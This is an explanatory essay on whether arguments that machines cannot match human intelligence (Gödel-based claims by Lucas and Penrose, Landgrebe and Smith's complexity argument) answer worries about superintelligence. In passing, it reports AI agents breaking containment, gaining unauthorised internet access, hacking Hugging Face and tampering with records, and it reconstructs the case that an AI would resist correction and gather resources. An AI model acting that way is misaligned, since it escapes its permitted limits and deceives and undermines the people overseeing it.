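# Does the argument that machines cannot match human intelligence across all domains answer the worry about superintelligence?

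## What the argument claims, and what the worry about superintelligence claims

Some philosophers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists use the no-path argument to explain why they don't worry about superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain. They argue that there is no way to build a machine that matches human ability across all domains, or at least no way to build one soon. A machine that cannot match humans cannot far surpass them either, so they conclude that there is no need to plan for superintelligence. People who do worry think that engineers could build a machine with human-level general ability, that far more capable machines could follow, possibly within months, and that humans could then lose the ability to direct or stop them.

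### Terms

Narrow AI does one kind of task. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Each does its task better than any human but can't do other tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human ability across all, or nearly all, cognitive domains. Definitions differ in how much ability they require and how they measure it. Among those collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one requires a system that does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, while others are based on test scores or the effect on the whole economy. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. These differences matter because a proof that no machine can equal humans at everything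 would not rule out one that does most things as well as the median person.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models are hard to put in either category. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their profile on researchers' framework of ten cognitive domains as "jagged", with strengths in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and weaknesses in long-term memory storage and speed.

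Definitions of superintelligence vary too. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines it as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues define it as a machine that reliably outperforms an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time.

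A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or a few years. The mechanism people usually propose for it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. But recursive self-improvement can happen without any takeoff if the term is used as broadly as the philosopher Toby Ord uses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He applies it to anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode, only speed progress up by some multiple, or soon fizzle out.

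### The worry as a chain

The scenario has three steps:

1. Someone builds AGI.
2. Superintelligence follows, perhaps quickly.
3. Humans may be unable to control it.

The classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design even better machines. Genewein and colleagues list three routes besides self-improvement: more computing power for the same kind of system, a new kind of system, and large collectives of AIs working together. They also point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks from the start. A persistent weakness could therefore delay AGI but also shorten the remaining distance to superintelligence, since the machine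 would have had longer to pull ahead of people in everything else. Genewein and colleagues leave open how quickly superintelligence would follow.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the last step. People find it hard to specify what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A capable machine has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because each of these helps with nearly any goal. It may therefore resist when its makers try to correct a mistake, and a superintelligent machine would probably foresee their moves. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) warns that if self-improvement takes off, keeping humans in the loop may be hard even when the AI is trying to help them, because the process runs too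 fast or the judgements are too complex.

Many people who are not worried about superintelligence accept that AGI may come but reject this last step. The most common reply among AI researchers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, is that "we can always just switch it off". Alan Turing considered that possibility and put little faith in it. The no-path argument is different because it rejects an earlier step, the arrival of AGI.

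### Denying the start of the chain

Chalmers wrote the scenario out as premises so that readers could see what an opponent has to deny. He calls human-level machine intelligence "AI", intelligence beyond the smartest human "AI+", and superintelligence "AI++". His first premise is that there will be AI. The later ones are that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He allows roughly centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and makes an exception for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision to stop.

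The no-path argument denies the flat prediction. The claim of a fast takeoff is one of the conditionals with a shorter deadline, and it concerns what happens after AGI exists. An engineer who shows that a dam will hold gives the town below reason to relax, but hasn't found out how quickly the water would reach it if the dam broke. Similarly, a sceptic can be right that AGI is out of reach without giving any reason to think that a takeoff after AGI would be slow.

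Probabilities make the separation plain. Write A for the building of AGI by some date, S for superintelligence following soon after, and L for a loss of control over it. Then the chance that the whole chain comes about is

P(A) × P(S given A) × P(L given A and S).

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the product is 0.09. If a sceptic persuades someone to lower the first value to 0.1, the product falls fivefold, to 0.018. But the other two values stay the same, so if AGI arrives anyway, the chance of trouble from then on is still 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. The other two values become irrelevant only if the first is zero, and only the boldest form of the no-path argument claims that it is.

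Conversely, someone may expect AGI within a few years but doubt that anything dramatic will follow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Evidence for a slow takeoff would answer part of the worry without relying on the no-path argument.

### Three strengths of the no-path argument

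The impossibility version of the argument is that nobody can ever build AGI. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. The University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), quotes Smith as saying, "An AGI is impossible." It compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine and concludes that the Singularity, by which it means the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable, will not occur.

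The method version of the argument is that today's techniques cannot produce AGI. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, and other sceptics argue this in a 2025 article on Slashdot, a technology news site. According to the article, machines typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before, and deal poorly with anything that does not resemble the past. On this view, human-level intelligence will require at least one big idea that nobody has had yet.

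In the distance version of the argument, AGI is possible but very far off. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took this position in 2008. He allowed that it might happen someday, but said "I doubt it will happen in the next couple of centuries," as quoted on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong.

A fair way to test any version of the argument is to assume it is sound and see which parts of the superintelligence scenario could still happen.

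A sound impossibility proof would do the most to answer the worry. Superintelligence by definition means far exceeding humans in virtually every domain, so a machine that can never match humans across the domains can never be superintelligent. But the proof would have to cover more than one or two domains, because a machine that fell short only in those could still far exceed humans in virtually all the others and count as superintelligent. A sound method argument would leave the entire scenario possible through some other technique. A sound distance argument would leave it possible at a later date, and the outcome would then depend on what people did with the time.

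Sceptics disagree on that last point. According to LessWrong, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the risk from AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from more immediate threats. A panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened on the long-term future was also sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control, but still recommended research on verifying how complex computer systems behave. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) give a reason to side with the panel. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and it may take longer than developing AGI. A forecast of AGI in a century is therefore reassuring only alongside some estimate of how long the safety work will take.

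### Danger short of full generality

The no-path argument is about matching humans in every domain. The scenario needs less than that at several points.

Some catastrophic risks from AI do not depend on AGI. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the worry about machines with their own goals from the worry about accidents and misuse, and only the first typically assumes general intelligence. Their example of misuse is a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a very narrow AI system, designed to find medicines, and easily used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. This risk is not part of the three-step chain, so a defender of the no-path argument can accept it without conceding anything about superintelligence.

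Automated AI research bears on the chain more directly, because a machine can be good at improving AI and bad at many other things. The survey of AI researchers' views uses a separate term for such a system, ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is largely digital, it has many clear measures of success, it offers a large competitive advantage, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it themselves. If they are right, the feedback loop that was supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence could start before anyone has built AGI, and might be what produces it. The loop also carries risks that don't require an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that it would probably speed up the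 development of AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond, and that a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

People have already lost control, on a small scale, of AI systems that nobody considers superintelligent. Chan and colleagues recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 of the company's AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People regained control, and the incident was far from a catastrophe, but it counts against the idea that only a machine with every human ability can act outside the limits its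 makers set.

Generality still matters. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that narrow systems, even superhuman ones, are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They even suggest deliberately building narrow systems that lack expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman in a few domains long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, with risk generally rising along each of them. On this view, a machine becomes dangerous by degrees, rather than all at once when it matches humans in the last remaining domain. Much depends on which domains it lacks. A machine that could never write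 great poetry would still be worrying if it could plan, persuade, hack and do AI research, but much less so if it could never make long plans in an unfamiliar world.

### "Not by this method" and "not soon"

The method version is a claim about techniques, though people often hear it as a claim about dates. It becomes a claim about dates only if we add the premise that the missing idea will take a long time to find and then a long time to put to use. Frosst's point that nobody has yet had the idea is compatible with somebody having it next spring or in fifty years.

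An impossibility claim can also turn out to cover only certain methods or mechanisms. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith establish at most a practical impossibility for current mathematical techniques, and have not excluded other kinds of theory. If that is correct, they have not shown that machines will never match human intelligence. Chalmers had made a similar reply to two earlier critics. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no ordinary computation can reproduce human thought, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Both allowed, or could allow, that the brain is some other kind of physical mechanism, in which case engineers might one day build a machine of that kind.

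A missing idea gives some grounds for expecting delay, because nobody can schedule a discovery and a field may wait decades for one. But past waits are a weaker guide once machines take part in the search. Chan and colleagues count new paradigms in AI among the advances that automated research could produce, alongside better data and more efficient code. A language model might therefore help find a method for building AGI even if it could never become one itself.

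## Gödel's theorem as a proof that machines cannot match minds

One of the best-known defences of the impossibility version of the no-path argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used it in 1961 to argue that no machine can do everything a human mind can do, and Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. If they are right, every computer that anyone could program has a limitation that human mathematicians do not share.

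### The theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving statements from them. The axioms and rules must be exact enough that a computer could check whether a series of lines is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved, in his first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic has a true statement of arithmetic that it cannot prove.

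Benacerraf (2003) sketches the proof in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967. Gödel gave a number to every formula and every finite series of formulas. Whether a series proves a formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which a system that handles arithmetic can express. Gödel used this numbering to build a sentence, G, that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in this system".

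Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G. It could therefore also prove that G is provable, which is the negation of G, and it would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

The system can reproduce most of this reasoning about itself. It can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Much of the dispute about minds and machines is about the condition that the system is consistent.

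### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough time and paper could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
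3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever. He replies that some finite rule must generate the additions, so the whole machine still corresponds to a formal system and still has a Gödel sentence, which is not among those added. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a particular machine and he then finds something that machine cannot do. Lucas (1968) later explained in *Satan stultified* that he offers a scheme for disproving each claim that the mind is a particular machine,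 rather than a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine.

### Turing's answer

Turing had already answered an objection of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted a related result, which he had proved himself, that even a digital computer with unlimited memory will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. But he replied that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that finding a question that one machine cannot answer correctly is a "petty triumph", since another machine may be able to answer it and nobody can triumph over all machines at once.

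Lucas, writing after Turing, answered the remark about petty triumphs by saying that he was asking whether a mind and a machine are the same, and that a single failure is enough to show they are not. This is a fair point about theories of the mind. But the worry about superintelligence concerns which is more capable, and Turing's remark still holds for that question.

The missing proof is a bigger problem for Lucas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts an example that C. Whiteley published in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it. Having a blind spot of this sort therefore does not show that a reasoner lacks a mind. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025)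 also looks for limits on AI systems, but it does not aim to separate them from human reasoners, as Lucas did.

### Do people know that they are consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine, a person must also know that the system is consistent. If the system is a proposed model of that person's mind, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent, which a mind that was a consistent formal system could not prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

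Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, and a human cannot prove any sentence that the system cannot.

Lucas replies that people contradict themselves by mistake and take back one of the claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system would prove any statement. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false, and inconsistencies can stay hidden. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years before Heawood refuted it.

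Correcting mistakes does not set people apart from machines either, because a program can also withdraw earlier conclusions when they contradict each other. Lucas thinks Gödel's method still works against such a program. However, the statements it eventually settles on may not be the theorems of any formal system, and in that case Gödel's theorem does not apply to them in the form he needs.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes that the blind spot exists. It argues that the formula Gödel used to express consistency demands more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify that its actual derivations are free of contradiction. The Gödel sentence remains unprovable in the system, so Lucas could keep his second step, but he would have to drop the claim that a mind can verify its own consistency while a machine cannot.

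### Machines that do not know their own program

Lucas can construct a machine's Gödel sentence only if he knows its program. Benacerraf points out that if someone handed Lucas the machine in a sealed box, Lucas would have no reason to expect that he could work out the program from the machine's output.

Benacerraf restates the argument with explicit assumptions to find what does follow from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that a mathematician proves only truths, and that some program can prove everything she can. Suppose also that she can show both that the program handles arithmetic and that she can prove everything it can. Because she proves only truths, her results are consistent, and she can show this. The program's results are among hers, so she can also prove that the program is consistent. But the program can prove whatever she can, so it can prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second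 theorem it must then be inconsistent. Its results are among hers, so hers are inconsistent too, which contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths.

At least one of the suppositions must be false. Lucas concludes that no program can match her. Benacerraf replies that the false supposition may instead be about what she can show about the program. She may be a machine whose program is too complex for her to recognise as her own.

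Lucas has replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the Gödel sentence, and that he need not respond until his opponent names a specific machine. This reply works against someone who claims to have the program of the human mind, but not against someone who claims only that such a program exists. AI developers do not need to claim even that, since they can build a machine that performs as well as people without knowing what program, if any, a human brain runs.

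Benacerraf also finds Lucas's use of "prove" ambiguous. Neither a machine nor Lucas can derive the machine's Gödel sentence from the machine's axioms, but Lucas can argue informally that the sentence is true. Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine from making the same argument, provided that the machine does not count it as a proof in its system.

### Penrose's strengthened version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argues that human mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) agrees, but thinks they may be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell. Penrose finds this implausible, arguing that people could check the algorithm's axioms and rules, and that natural selection would not have favored a program for advanced mathematics in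 our ancestors. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a neat list of axioms and rules. Logicians could in principle convert it into one, but the rules might then be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could see that they were valid.

The book also contains a newer argument that does not require anyone to inspect the program. Penrose (1996), in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, restates it. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to humans, or in his shorthand, "I am F". A mathematician can then reason:

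1. If I am F, then F is sound, because I trust my methods of proof.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, then F′ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
4. But I have just reached G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture whatever I can work out from that assumption. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

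Chalmers considers this argument free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. His reply is that the trouble comes from the premise that we know we are sound, and that this premise leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner that is not a computer. Write B(K) for "I believe K", and use Gödel's method to construct a sentence K for which

K ↔ not B(K).

A reasoner who understands her own reasoning can work out that if she believed K, she would also believe a contradiction. If she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe K. That conclusion is equivalent to K, so she now believes K and has contradicted herself. The derivation does not assume that she is a machine, so Chalmers gives up the premise that we know for certain that we are sound and allows that we may be formal systems.

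Penrose answers by considering only statements that a particular computation never stops. K is not a statement of that kind, so a reasoner that judges only such statements can trust its own judgments without contradiction. His example is an imaginary reasoner that by definition asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This shows that a reasoner can coherently trust itself on these statements, but not that human mathematicians deserve such trust, since the imaginary reasoner is always right only because it is defined that way.

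Penrose replies that he means an ideal of what people could perceive in principle, against which they correct their errors. He allows that actual mathematicians might seem computational even if the ideal is not, though he asks how they could come so close to the ideal. But a machine only has to match actual mathematicians to match human ability in mathematics.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), who sets out general theorems against both Lucas and Penrose, accepts that Gödel's work does imply that we cannot prove our own consistency. This limit on people gives them no advantage over machines.

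### Penrose's appeal to physics

Penrose wants a scientific explanation of the ability he ascribes to mathematicians. He reasons that if human understanding goes beyond computation, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looks for this process in quantum mechanics, in which a system can be in a superposition, a combination of alternative states. He proposes that a superposition involving enough mass becomes unstable and collapses into one of those states, and that the outcome may be non-computable. With Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein structures inside nerve cells, and that it changes the strength of the connections between cells.

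Penrose admitted that this physical theory "has yet to be discovered". Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to be easy to find there. Penrose conceded that keeping quantum states intact inside microtubules, and across the gaps between cells, is a fundamental problem for the proposal.

Penrose also accepts that his reasoning would equally rule out a mind that worked like an "oracle machine", an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, or like many still more powerful devices. He infers that the missing physics must be stranger than any of these. A critic could just as well infer that the argument proves too much, since it leaves so few kinds of law for a mind to follow. Even if the theory were right, it would rule out AGI only on ordinary computers.

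### What machine-checked proofs show

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. These axioms and rules make up a formal system, so every proof the checker accepts establishes a theorem of that system. Lucas never denied that machines can prove such theorems, so no number of them could refute him. An AI limited to proofs the checker accepts cannot prove the system's own Gödel sentence, however many other results it proves.

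Such proofs do show how much mathematics a formal system can prove. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a procedure in which language models solved five of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled almost a third of 66 open conjectures about cyclic numbers. The human only had to check that the formal version of each statement matched its intended meaning. In 2026 AI systems also produced machine-checked proofs of famous open conjectures. These problems did not require any human insight that a formal system cannot capture.

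An AI is also not confined to its proof checker's formal system. It can propose a stronger system that adds the old one's consistency as an axiom, and prove the old Gödel sentence there in a few lines. Lucas would say that the AI has only moved to a system with a new Gödel sentence, but a human mathematician who wanted a formal proof of the old sentence would do the same.

### Whether a superintelligence needs this insight

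Even if Lucas is right, a machine could still be a superintelligence. His argument shows only that a machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of its own program as true. He says himself that a machine may do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he calls the question it cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial".

The gap also would not keep a machine from doing AI research, which consists largely of writing code, running experiments and judging the results. An AI does not need to prove that its own reasoning is consistent in order to test whether a new training method works. To out-plan people, a machine has to predict what they will do and prepare for it, and neither task requires it to prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

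Inventing a new approach to AI may need something closer to what Gödel did when he turned the practice of proving into an object that mathematics could study. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) calls this "reflexive mathematics", and argues that asking whether language models can introspect does not settle whether they can do reflexive mathematics. Gödel's theorem does not show that machines lack this ability, which is different from seeing that one's own Gödel sentence is true.

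Penrose would reply that mathematicians see the truth of Gödel sentences through a general quality of understanding, which natural selection favoured because it is useful for much else. If machines lacked that quality, they would fall short in research and planning too. But this broader claim does not follow from Gödel's theorem. It is a prediction about what computers will be able to do, and part of it now looks wrong. In 1996 Penrose did not believe that a computer could produce the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the fictional robot mathematician in his book, but language models now converse fluently about mathematics and many other subjects.

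Lucas's position leaves even more room for the worry. He allows that a sufficiently complex artefact might begin to have a mind of its own and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then refuse to call it a machine, because nobody could understand the whole from the operation of its parts. This protects his thesis about machines but does not rule out an artificial superintelligence. He even describes such an artefact as "no longer entirely predictable and entirely docile", which is close to what people who worry about superintelligence fear.

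## Landgrebe and Smith: human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Lucas and Penrose looked for one particular thing that minds can do and machines cannot. Landgrebe and Smith defend the impossibility version for intelligence as a whole. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person, because nobody can find the mathematics to describe such intelligence. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and answers the main objections.

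Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics and, unlike Penrose, do not look for new physics in it. They argue that nobody can produce a model of the brain, though they do not deny that a computer could run one if somebody had it.

### The steps of the argument

In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
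2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages from past data can be a poor guide to what one system will do next.
3. Computers only run mathematical models. To reproduce a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can obtain adequate models of this kind for complex systems.
5. The only way to engineer an AGI is to reproduce the human brain and nervous system in software. So an AGI is impossible.

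"Complex" is a technical term here. Its opposite is a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Even a very complicated machine can be a logic system. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems. The parts and their functions change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. The system draws energy from outside, so it does not settle into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can produce a large difference later. It is also non-ergodic. Living things have all seven features.

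"Adequate" has a technical meaning too. A model is adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a set of requirements. It can be almost exact or contain errors that make no difference to meeting those requirements.

Landgrebe and Smith also separate three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They mainly mean the mathematical sense. Their example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

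### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if the average along one path over a long time equals the average over all possible paths. Dice are a simple case. One person who rolls a die a million times will get almost the same average as a million people who each roll once. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average along a single path, and the right side is the average over all paths. If the two differ, or if the left side never converges, the process is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is, over time, equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. If somebody heats or shakes the bottle, the molecules stop behaving ergodically.

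They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor over many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so their average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses has a growth factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

so she loses about 5% a round.

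Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but a player with one win and one loss has only $90. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A very small number of lucky players hold nearly all the money. Anyone who used the average to predict how much a typical player would have would be badly wrong.

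However, the gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. Two lines of arithmetic describe it completely and give the right answer for both the crowd and the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. So the impossibility of modelling complex systems must come from their other features, and the gamble provides no evidence about those.

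### What they conclude about machine learning

Developers train a model f on examples, each of which pairs an input x with a correct output y. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The average loss over n examples is the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

What matters in practice is the true risk, the expected loss on the cases that the model will meet in use:

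R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)].

A low loss on fresh test examples is good evidence of a low true risk if the test examples and later cases come from the same probability distribution. That evidence no longer holds under distribution shift, when later cases differ from the data the model learned from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution always shifts and no sample of human behaviour is ever good enough to learn from. Excellent test results therefore do not guarantee good performance in the future.

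Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't prove failure. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no statistical guarantee of driving safely in Lisbon, but will probably manage. How much a change in conditions worsens performance depends on what has changed and what has stayed the same, and people usually have to test to find out.

The same reasoning applies to people, who also learn from a limited past and then act in a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But this describes the ability without explaining how brains come to have it, so we can't tell whether a trained machine could have it too.

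Simon poses a dilemma about what it means to cope with a complex world. If coping means controlling complex systems as well as someone with adequate models could, people do not cope. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb such as packing for both sun and rain, a computer might cope too, since rules of thumb are often easy to compute.

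### Two arguments that computers could do what brains do

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved for neural networks around 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then there is a neural network g, with a single layer of units between its input and its output, such that

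|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every x in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, it seems that some network can produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. The theorem also covers only a bounded region, whereas the real world is open and keeps changing. And it assumes a stable function to approximate, which they doubt exists for intelligence.

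Landgrebe and Smith are right that the theorem does not show that AGI is achievable, but their doubt about stability is less convincing, because a fixed function can still respond to change. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so the same network can answer the same question differently in different contexts. Simon adds that they sometimes treat the theorem as a limitation, as if it showed that neural networks can only fit curves, when approximating any continuous function is a remarkably general ability.

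A different argument relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 and which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, since ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly by his strict standard. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate it.

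Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem.
- Even if it is true, somebody would have to supply the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that.
- A perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

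The point about measurement is a good reason to think that nobody will build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But it also weakens the comparison with a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would break a law of physics, and Landgrebe and Smith are not claiming that an AGI would, since they now say that their position is compatible with brains being simulable in principle. The reply about a single path does not help them, because a person's brain does not contain a predictive model of its whole environment either. A simulation that did whatever a competent person's brain does would match that person's ability without such a model.

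### Does an AGI need a model of the brain?

The computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that AI researchers do not need to reproduce the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes emulation, in which a machine does something exactly as a person does, from simulation, in which it gets the same results by any method. Human abilities vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

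Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI supports him on this point. They count a machine as an AGI if it handles the problems in people's surroundings about as adequately as people do. This definition doesn't mention the brain. Their whole argument depends on a separate premise, that emulating the brain is the only way to succeed.

Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. When they discuss self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport suggests judging the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that an adequate model, as they define it, may contain harmless errors. But they would then have to show that every possible model of intelligence has errors serious enough to keep it below the human level, and the difficulty of modelling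 a brain exactly does not show that.

Simon makes a related point with hurricanes. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a program that makes every choice a particular woman would make, but possible to build one as intelligent as she is.

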